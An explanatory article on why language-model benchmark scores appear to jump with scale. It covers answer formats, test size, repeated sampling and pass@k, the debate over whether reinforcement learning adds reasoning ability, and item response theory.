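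Du and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work by Xia and colleagues, who found that the probability of correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The wrong options also became more probable, and the two probabilities diverged only towards the end of training. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LaMDA. One therefore can't infer much about the score from a smooth rise in the correct option's probability without also knowing how the wrong options' probabilities changed.

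### Probability on the wrong options

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much each scoring step weakens the relationship between scores and scale. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models, some of which include many sizes and many copies saved at different points in training. For every question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and the compute used to train it, where 1 means that the score always rises with compute.

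On ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, about 90% of the items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities made no difference to rank correlations because it doesn't change the order of the models. Restricting the scores to the listed options cut that share to about 40%. Switching from there to the Brier score changed little, while switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The metrics usually ranked in the same order on the other benchmarks and model families. That order held in at least 82% to 90% of the combinations the researchers checked, depending on the type of correlation.

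The damage happens at the restriction step because the wrong options first enter the calculation there. In the researchers' example, the correct option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. The model scores 1 if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but 0 if it all falls on one of them. The correct option guarantees a point if its share of the four options' total probability is above 0.5 and no point if its share is below 0.25. Between those values, the score depends on how the rest is divided.

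Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to the correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. This is plausible because a larger model is better at recognising what sort of answer a question needs, and good wrong options are also answers of that sort. But among cases with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options still varied by many orders of magnitude.

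The researchers argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy isn't a simple sum of probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another doesn't change the correct option's probability, but it can change which option ranks first if either wrong option was close to the lead. The average probability on wrong options across a benchmark is therefore of little use for predicting accuracy. A forecaster would need to track the probability of each wrong option on each question, and the researchers leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

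Their result also shows a limit of the Brier score. The score avoids the 0-or-1 decision at the end of the calculation, but it uses the rescaled shares, so the wrong options have already weakened its connection with scale. Using a smoother metric can't restore the information lost in rescaling.

This doesn't show that multiple-choice scores must jump. Fluctuating probabilities on the wrong options make a curve irregular and hard to extend, but MMLU's curve stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose, so something else must explain why so many models were stuck at 25%. The flat stretch may explain some of the weak correlations. One of the five families was Pythia, whose models all score at chance on the standard version of MMLU, and scores that stay at chance can't correlate strongly with compute.

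### Knowing the answer but not the letter

To answer a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, a model has to identify Paris as the answer, find Paris in the list and produce the letter next to it. Researchers call the step from an answer to its label symbol binding. A model trained to predict ordinary text gets much more practice at continuing "The capital of France is" than at matching letters to a list. It could therefore complete that sentence correctly and still choose a letter at random, or always choose A.

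In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a task that tests symbol binding without requiring knowledge. The prompt tells the model that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. All ten models in the study, from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, were 100% accurate when they could write the colour instead of a letter, so any failure on the lettered version must be due to the format.

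Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the correct option through all four positions and repeated the test with the labels Q, Z, R and X and with the numbers 1 to 4. This prevents a model that always picks the same letter from scoring more than 25%. Most of the models passed, but some failed even though the answer was in the prompt. Many of those that passed did much worse on real benchmarks. For example, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo scored 100% on the colour task with ordinary letters, but 62% on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag and 54% on MMLU. The researchers attribute the errors on real benchmarks to the difficulty of the questions, since these models could clearly handle the letters.

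They also looked for where the network chooses the letter. They ran a question with the correct answer in one position, saved the network's internal state at one layer, and inserted it into a run of the same question with the answer in another position. If the model switched to the letter from the first run, that layer must carry the choice. In the Olmo chat model, which has 32 layers, layer 24 had this effect on both the colour task and HellaSwag. The same few layers mattered across datasets, even though the model's accuracy varied widely. This suggests that the model has a shared mechanism for choosing letters, and learning it could change its answers to thousands of unrelated questions at once.

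A simple model shows how that would produce a jump. Let k be the share of answers a model knows, and let f be the share of those it can match to the right letter. If it guesses evenly on everything else, its expected score with four options is

score = 0.25 + 0.75 × k × f

The table applies this to five imaginary models whose knowledge grows by the same amount each time.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
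|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Score if all five can use letters | 40% | 47.5% | 55% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Score if only models 4 and 5 can | 25% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 70% |

In the last row, the score jumps by 37.5 points between models 3 and 4, but only 7.5 of those points come from new knowledge. The Brier score would not remove this jump. The first three models' letter probabilities contain no information about the questions, so no metric calculated from them can measure the models' knowledge. A cloze test could, because it does not require a letter as the answer.

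Du and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation poorly. They gave their models worked examples for both MMLU and RACE, a reading test that also consists of multiple-choice exam questions. RACE scores improved steadily from the start of training, while MMLU scores stayed at chance for a long time. If an inability to use the format had held the models back on MMLU, it should have held them back on RACE too. Du and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies a passage that contains the answers, while MMLU requires specialist knowledge. Neither benchmark isolates symbol binding as the colour task does, but the comparison is a good reason to doubt that the answer letters explain every flat MMLU curve.

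### The same facts in six formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested when during training a model can first use the same facts in different formats. They tested 105 saved copies of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training. The test covered 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, and used ten wordings for each format.

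They counted a fact as available in a format once the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They counted a format as learned when at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

| Format | Example | Training step at which the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap and instructions | 70,000 |
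| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four numbered options | 99,000 |
| Negated multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?", with two options | 868,000 |
| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | A later stage of training on long texts |

The model first succeeded on the open question and on ordinary multiple choice only one saved copy apart. The copies were about 14,000 steps apart, so the order of the two is uncertain. That spacing is too small to explain the delay before negated multiple choice, because the model needed almost nine times as much training to pick out the city that isn't the capital of France as to pick out the one that is. For most of the training, someone who tested only the negated format would have concluded that the model had no usable knowledge of capitals.

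Elhelo and colleagues also tested the idea that a model has a single store of facts and only needs to learn each format to use it. If so, a model that can recall a fact in one format and has learned a second format should be able to give the same fact in the second. This prediction failed for 48% of 1,031 combinations of fact and format, and 50% of the time in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

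For ordinary multiple choice, 72% of the facts appeared by the expected time, the highest rate of the six formats, compared with 42% for negated multiple choice and 32% for completion. The formula above treats format as either on or off, which is therefore a tolerable approximation for ordinary multiple choice and a poor one for the other formats. Even the 72% may overstate how well the approximation works, because, as the researchers point out, a fact can appear on time for unrelated reasons.

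Facts that the model could first give by completing a sentence usually carried over to other formats. Of the facts it first got right in ordinary or negated multiple choice, only 3% to 42% appeared on time in formats other than true or false, depending on the pair of formats. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that telling options apart requires less knowledge than producing an answer. A model can pick Paris as the capital of France from a list that also contains Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia without being able to name it unprompted. A multiple-choice score can thus understate a model's knowledge before the model learns the format and overstate it afterwards.

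There is some evidence that this separation also exists inside the networks. In several other open models, the researchers searched for small groups of components that supported one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in OLMo 2, disabling such a group reduced performance on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, and by no more than 8% elsewhere. The search favoured groups that could be disabled with little damage elsewhere, so the results show that separable components exist, but not that everything about a fact is stored separately by format. Still, it may be too simple to say that a model has a fact and merely lacks the means to express it.

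### Practising for the test

If format matters this much, a model that has practised the format will look more capable than one that hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer material to the training data, or choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark scores. It differs from leaking test questions into the training data, because the model may never see those questions. The researchers consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

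They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet gone through the further training that turns them into chatbots. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report practices that might count as training on the test task, and fitted this formula to the scores:

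A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the level of compute at which scores begin to rise, and α sets how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and retested it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the advantage was half a percentage point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training than newer ones, and many rose from chance to more than ten points above it.

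Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers could not check directly how much of the extra training the newer models had received. Instead, they tried to reproduce the gap by giving some older models one round of that training and comparing them with the same models without it. The trained versions led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead, and the difference vanished when both groups received further training of this kind.

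Testers normally use the cloze format for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, and newer models had no significant advantage on either. The researchers got more specific evidence by rewriting both benchmarks in MMLU's lettered format and testing MMLU in the cloze format.

| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format (points) | Gap in lettered format | Lettered gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
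| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions are the same in both formats, so the newer models' lead can't come mainly from knowing more of the answers. Memorisation of test questions is also an unlikely cause, because it should have helped in the cloze format too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the standard version of MMLU tests a mix of knowledge and skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

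### What happened to the jump

The researchers next gave the older models MMLU practice in stages and refitted the formula at each stage. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance (FLOP) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
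| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Without practice, MMLU scores rose above chance at close to 10²² FLOP, a level of compute at which Wei and colleagues' models still scored at chance. With 64,000 practice questions, scores rose above chance with about one twenty-third as much compute. In terms of the Pythia family, the starting point moved from the 6.9-billion-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. GSM8K scores followed a similar pattern.

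The metric was accuracy throughout, so the change in the curve came entirely from the models' preparation. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not remove the sharp improvement on MMLU or on the lettered versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The cloze format produced smoother curves, even with accuracy as the metric. On multiple-choice tests, changing the answer format can therefore affect the curve more than changing the metric.

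Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe emergence as disappearing gradually with practice. One could also say that it moves to a much smaller model size, since even the fully practised models have a fitted point where scores start to rise. The difference is minor for anyone forecasting a large model from small ones, because small models now provide a trend to extend. But practice has not removed the flat stretch, and a small enough model may still learn nothing useful from 64,000 questions.

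The result also can't show that every model at chance on MMLU had hidden knowledge, because thirty million tokens of exam questions from other benchmarks may teach some facts as well as the format. The cloze results avoid this problem because they involve no extra training, and they also indicate that much of the difference between older and newer models comes from the format.

### What an adjusted score measures

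A score after equal practice measures what a model can do once someone has trained it for that type of test. This helps developers choose a base model to adapt, because most base models get further training before use. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia seemed to gain nothing from being larger. After practice, all three families followed similar trends. The unadjusted score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what a finished model will do today.

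After the adjustment, the fitted formula accounts for 99% of the variation in MMLU accuracy and 96% in GSM8K accuracy, and whether a model is new or old adds almost nothing. Adjusted scores therefore mostly reflect how much compute went into training each model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far newer models improved on the best earlier score at each level of compute, and found that equal practice reduced this improvement by a factor of about six on MMLU and five on GSM8K. Plotting scores against training compute leaves out a practical gain, however. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matches Llama 2 with 70 billion for similar training compute, and the smaller model costs much less to run.

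The adjustment is easier to interpret for MMLU than for GSM8K. MMLU is a knowledge test, and answering with a letter is incidental to it, so it makes sense to remove the influence of that format. GSM8K is meant to test the ability to work through word problems, and training on 600,000 mathematics examples is practice in mathematics itself. If newer models do better because they have had more of this practice, they may well be better at such problems. Calling their advantage a confound is reasonable when comparing training methods, but less so when asking whether the models can do school mathematics.

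Equal practice also does not remove any clues in the options themselves. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four language models the options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat the score from always choosing the most common answer, once by 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this. Practice on thousands of multiple-choice questions could make a model better at using such clues, and neither the adjusted score nor the Brier score would distinguish this skill from knowledge of the subject.

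## Too few items, attempts and models

A benchmark score estimates a model's success rate from a limited number of answers, so it depends partly on how many answers the tester collects. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating how often a coin lands on heads. After one flip the estimate must be 0 or 1, and after two it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. They define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can register. For a test of n items with one attempt at each, the resolution is 1/n, so a 100-item test can't produce a score between 0% and 1%.

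### Three models on a 100-item test

Suppose that three models of increasing size have true success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 | Chance of scoring 1 | What a tester usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9% | 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.03% | Between 5 and 16 |

Each model is ten times as reliable as the one before, but the scores are typically 0, 1 and 10. The first two models both score 0 about a third of the time. A reader would then conclude that the first two models lack the ability and that it appears in the third.

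A score of 0 is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failures and no successes, any rate up to about 3/n is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. On a 100-item test the limit is 3%, so the true rate could be 0.1% or 1%. If the smallest model's rate is 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

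Exact-match scoring makes the problem worse. Under the power-of-L formula, models that get 0.1%, 1% and 10% of five-token answers exactly right are getting about 25%, 40% and 63% of tokens right. A test of 100 such answers contains 500 tokens, which is enough to distinguish the three models easily with a partial-credit score.

Small tests can also create jumps by chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of getting any item right, their scores on a 100-item test will differ by 14 points or more about one time in 20. On a 30-item test, they will differ by about 25 points or more equally often.

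### A larger arithmetic test

Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that the small GPT-3 models' true accuracy on arithmetic was above zero, even under exact match. When they generated more problems for both arithmetic tasks, all four models scored above chance.

The best blind guess at the sum of two four-digit numbers is right about once in 9,000 attempts, so a model can beat chance and still be useless as a calculator. But the result is evidence against describing the ability as absent from the smaller models. It also helps forecasters, because small positive scores, unlike a row of zeros, can form a trend on a logarithmic axis. Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone who prefers a harsh metric to collect enough data to measure low scores accurately.

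That advice is easy to follow for arithmetic, since a program can generate any number of sums. It is harder for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, because each problem needs its own unit tests. Long tasks for AI agents are even more expensive to create, and the evaluation group METR has only a small number of them.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the same items and increased the number of attempts. Its method, PassUntil, has a model answer each item repeatedly until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on attempt 4,000, the estimate is 0.025%. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and capped attempts per item at 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for their other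 tasks.

PassUntil requires the model to pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the addition example at the start, the small model gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.05 and always wrote a different one. With random sampling, it would write the correct digit about once in 20 attempts, and PassUntil would detect this.

If testing on an item stops at the first success, on attempt K, the estimated success rate of 1/K is noisy and, on average, too high. For many items with a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because occasional early successes raise the average. Waiting for more successes reduces this error but takes more attempts.

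To predict larger models, Hu and colleagues used nearly the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues. If N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants, taking logarithms twice turns its curve into a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

They trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code and text. Each series had seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the line to the six smallest models and predicted the success rate of the largest. In one version, they fitted a single line to the average over all items. In the other, they fitted each item separately and used the model's loss on the correct answer to help with items that the small models never solved.

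| Test and training data | Actual rate at 2.4 billion parameters | Prediction from the average | Prediction from separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05%, in the first row, is the best of four results. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a string of emojis, fitting the items separately gave an error of 19%, about twice that of the simpler method. The predictions are still impressive, because an ordinary test would have shown so little. Emoji Movie had 41 items, so with one attempt at each, even the largest model would most likely have scored 0.

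However, the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and its highest success rate was 6%. Hu and colleagues therefore showed that small models improve regularly while their success rates are near zero, but they didn't predict a rise from near zero to a high score.

PassUntil also needs tasks that a blind guess almost never solves. On such a task, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will probably succeed within about 600 attempts. On a four-option test, however, it takes about 30,000 answers to distinguish a success rate of 25.5% from the 25% expected by guessing. Accidental successes were a problem even on Emoji Movie, because the scorer looked for the film's title anywhere in the output. If the title was a common word such as "It", a model could pass without solving the item. Hu and colleagues removed nine such items because large and small models passed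 them at similar rates.

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Five of them didn't follow the straight line. Improvement sped up as the models grew, so a line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the performance of the larger ones. Multi-step reasoning can't explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits success on the whole answer, which slows improvement. The researchers suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the task and that a faster-improving one takes over at larger sizes. A curve that assumes two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it also had more adjustable numbers, and the researchers call their own test of the idea superficial.

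### How repeated attempts move a jump

Testers also use repeated attempts as a score in its own right. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to the same three models.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
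| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With ten attempts, the largest gain comes between the second and third models. With 100, it comes between the first and second, and with 1,000, even the first model solves most of the problems. A pass@k score reaches 50% when p is about 0.7/k, so with ten times as many attempts, the rise appears at a model one-tenth as reliable. Someone who compares a new model's pass@100 with an old model's pass@1 could report a jump from 1% to 63% even if both models have the same 1% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt.

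Testers don't have to run separate batches of k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the usual method, which generates a larger number of answers, n, and counts the correct ones, c. It then calculates the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k from n − c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

This works if the answers are independent and n is reasonably large compared with k.

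A model's pass@k score on a benchmark is the average of its pass@k over the items, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out, so it depends on how the model's successes are spread across them. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each item on any attempt, and another always solves a tenth of the items and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at 100 attempts per item the first scores almost 100% and the second still scores 10%. This difference is central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to language models.

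### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. RLVR has produced large gains on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models (the versions before RLVR) could not.

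In a comparison of pass@k curves for several model families, trained models did better than base models with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 fell.

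The results for individual problems explain the crossing. Training increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to find and adds no new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. This is a serious concern for AIME, an American school mathematics competition that both groups used, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve a given problem at least once about 12% of the time with 128 attempts and about 64% with 1,024.

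Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter language model check the reasoning in each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The researchers attributed the Minerva result to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, which the training hadn't covered.

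Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem and checked some reasoning by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Among the hardest AIME problems, 5 out of 6 did, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but the judging model has weaknesses too. With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if the judging model accepts even one faulty solution. Wen and colleagues tried stricter and looser voting rules to limit such errors.

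Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming problems, where lucky answers can't easily explain it because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by chance. But Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which a trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark. Guessing probably accounts for part of the base models' advantage on AIME, but that doesn't settle whether training can add abilities.

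### Results from 2026

Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the training method and data. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared base and trained versions of five models on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They point out that when every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. To address this, they showed the model a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before each round of training, which raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Since the worked solutions came from a teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model can pass on new ways of solving problems.

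*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary training can add solutions without a teacher. The researchers selected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The researchers say the base model cannot reach the selected problems at all, which is too strong. By the rule of three, 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%. A model with a true rate of 0.3% fails all 256 attempts 46% of the time, and would then have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 with no training. A second experiment, which restricted training updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, is less open to this objection. It raised overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

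The losses may be concentrated among problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts this from a simple model in which training settles on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. Such losses are hard to measure on small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and treats the decline as a loss of diversity. Those scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the whole decline would amount to one problem.

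The evidence for agents is more favourable to reinforcement learning. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds, for several training algorithms, that trained agents stay ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grows. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with 16. However, 16 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, since Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

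A claim that training added an ability can be tested only for a stated number of attempts, and no choice of that number is neutral. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32 attempts because larger numbers reward lucky guesses, but that range could miss rare correct solutions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the limit of a model's ability as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts, so no finite test can confirm that a problem lies outside that set. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution.

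### Gaps between model sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as a third cause of apparent jumps, alongside the metric and the size of the test. Google's PaLM came in three sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and each larger model was roughly eight or nine times the size of the one before. Suppose the true score follows a smooth curve, 1/(1 + (200/N)²), where N is the number of parameters in billions. The table adds four sizes that Google could have trained in between.

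| Parameters (billions) | 8 | 16 | 31 | 62 | 125 | 250 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 8.8% | 28% | 61% | 88% |

The score rises by 79 points in one step with only the three real sizes, but the largest step is 33 points with all seven. The extra models would make the rise look more gradual, but each would add some noise because another seed could give a different score.

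Wei accepts that a curve might look smooth if researchers trained enough sizes, but argues that scores would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extending the flat part wouldn't predict the rise, no matter how many models lay on it. He points out that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but says some other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. He also notes that each LaMDA model was about twice the size of the one before, so wide gaps between sizes are a less convincing explanation for its jumps than for PaLM's.

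Wei is right that more model sizes alone don't help a forecaster whose test shows only zeros. But in the table, the scores at the four smallest sizes nearly quadruple from each size to the next. A 100-item test would miss most of that growth, which a test with thousands of items or attempts would detect. Scores that look flat may therefore become informative if testers measure them more precisely.

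Hu and colleagues' experiments show that this can work but has limits. On HumanEval, they found a usable trend among models with very low scores. But on three of their eight pattern tasks, the smallest one or two models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts at each of 20 questions. After two million failures, the rule of three puts the average success rate below about 1.5 in a million. Finding a trend among rates that low would take far more attempts than most testers could run.

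## How the mix of easy and hard items shapes the curve

More items make a score more precise, but the shape of a scaling curve also depends on how hard those items are. Adding a thousand easy sums to an arithmetic benchmark raises small models' scores above the minimum, and adding a thousand very hard ones lowers large models' scores below the maximum. Researchers can calculate these effects with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams.

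### Ability, difficulty and slope

The theory gives each model a single number for its ability, θ, and each item a number for its difficulty, b. A third number, the slope a, belongs to the item too. The chance that the model solves the item is a logistic function of the three:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly that chance changes around this point. With a slope of 4, a model half a unit below an item's difficulty solves it 12% of the time, and a model half a unit above solves it 88% of the time. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits this formula to eight benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and finds that slopes differ roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

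Multiple-choice items need a further number because even a very weak model sometimes guesses correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the usual extension, in which c is the chance of success for a model with minimal ability:

chance = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four options and even guessing, c is 0.25, so the curve starts at 25%.

Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by collecting many models' answers to many items and finding the values that make those answers most probable. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Scaling Laws* with 6,612 saved copies of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They found that a model's estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, so progress is steady in the sense that each doubling of compute adds about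 the same amount of ability.

### The same progress on two benchmarks

Suppose two benchmarks consist of items with a slope of 4. Every item in the first has a difficulty of 0, while difficulties in the second are spread evenly from −5 to 5. A series of models rises in ability from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Ability | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if all difficulties are 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Score if difficulties range from −5 to 5 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

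Both rows use the same models, the same metric and the same slope for every item, yet the score rises by 76 points on one benchmark and by 10 on the other. On the evenly spread benchmark, the weakest model already solves nearly all the items with difficulties below −1, and the strongest still fails nearly all those above 1, so only the items in between can affect the comparison much.

When the chance of answering each item correctly rises steeply with ability, a benchmark score is close to the share of items whose difficulty is below the model's ability. The scaling curve is therefore roughly a running count of items from easiest to hardest, and it rises fastest where the most items have similar difficulty. A jump may occur only because the benchmark's designers wrote many items of similar difficulty.

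However, this explanation needs evidence from outside the benchmark. The ability scale has no natural unit, so doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Someone with only the first row of the table can't tell whether ability rose a little and the items are steep, or ability rose a lot and the items are gentle. A second benchmark or a record of training compute can help distinguish the two cases.

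### Benchmarks built to be hard

Developers often want a new benchmark to be hard for current models, since one that models already pass soon becomes useless for comparing them. Suppose they start from the pool of items with difficulties from −5 to 5, and the best current model has an ability of 0. They drop items easier than 1 because that model solves too many of them, and items harder than 2 because they can't find experts to check the answers. The remaining difficulties are spread evenly from 1 to 2.

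| Ability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the full pool | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Score on the selected items | 0% | 0.4% | 17% | 83% | 99.6% | 100% |

The selected benchmark has a floor, where every model fails, and a ceiling, where every model succeeds. Between abilities of 1 and 2, its score rises by 66 points, while the score on the full pool rises by 10 points, as it does at every other step. The choice of items would therefore make it look as if years without progress were followed by a sudden breakthrough and then a halt.

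Filtering out the items a model solves can create a jump even between two equally able models. Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving any of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. A benchmark's developers test A once and keep the roughly 500 items it fails. On those items, A's recorded answers score 0%, while B scores about 50%. Retesting A would remove the difference if its errors were random, but if A gave the same answer every time, it would score 0% again. Developers who filter items against current models should therefore expect later models to score higher even if they are no more able.

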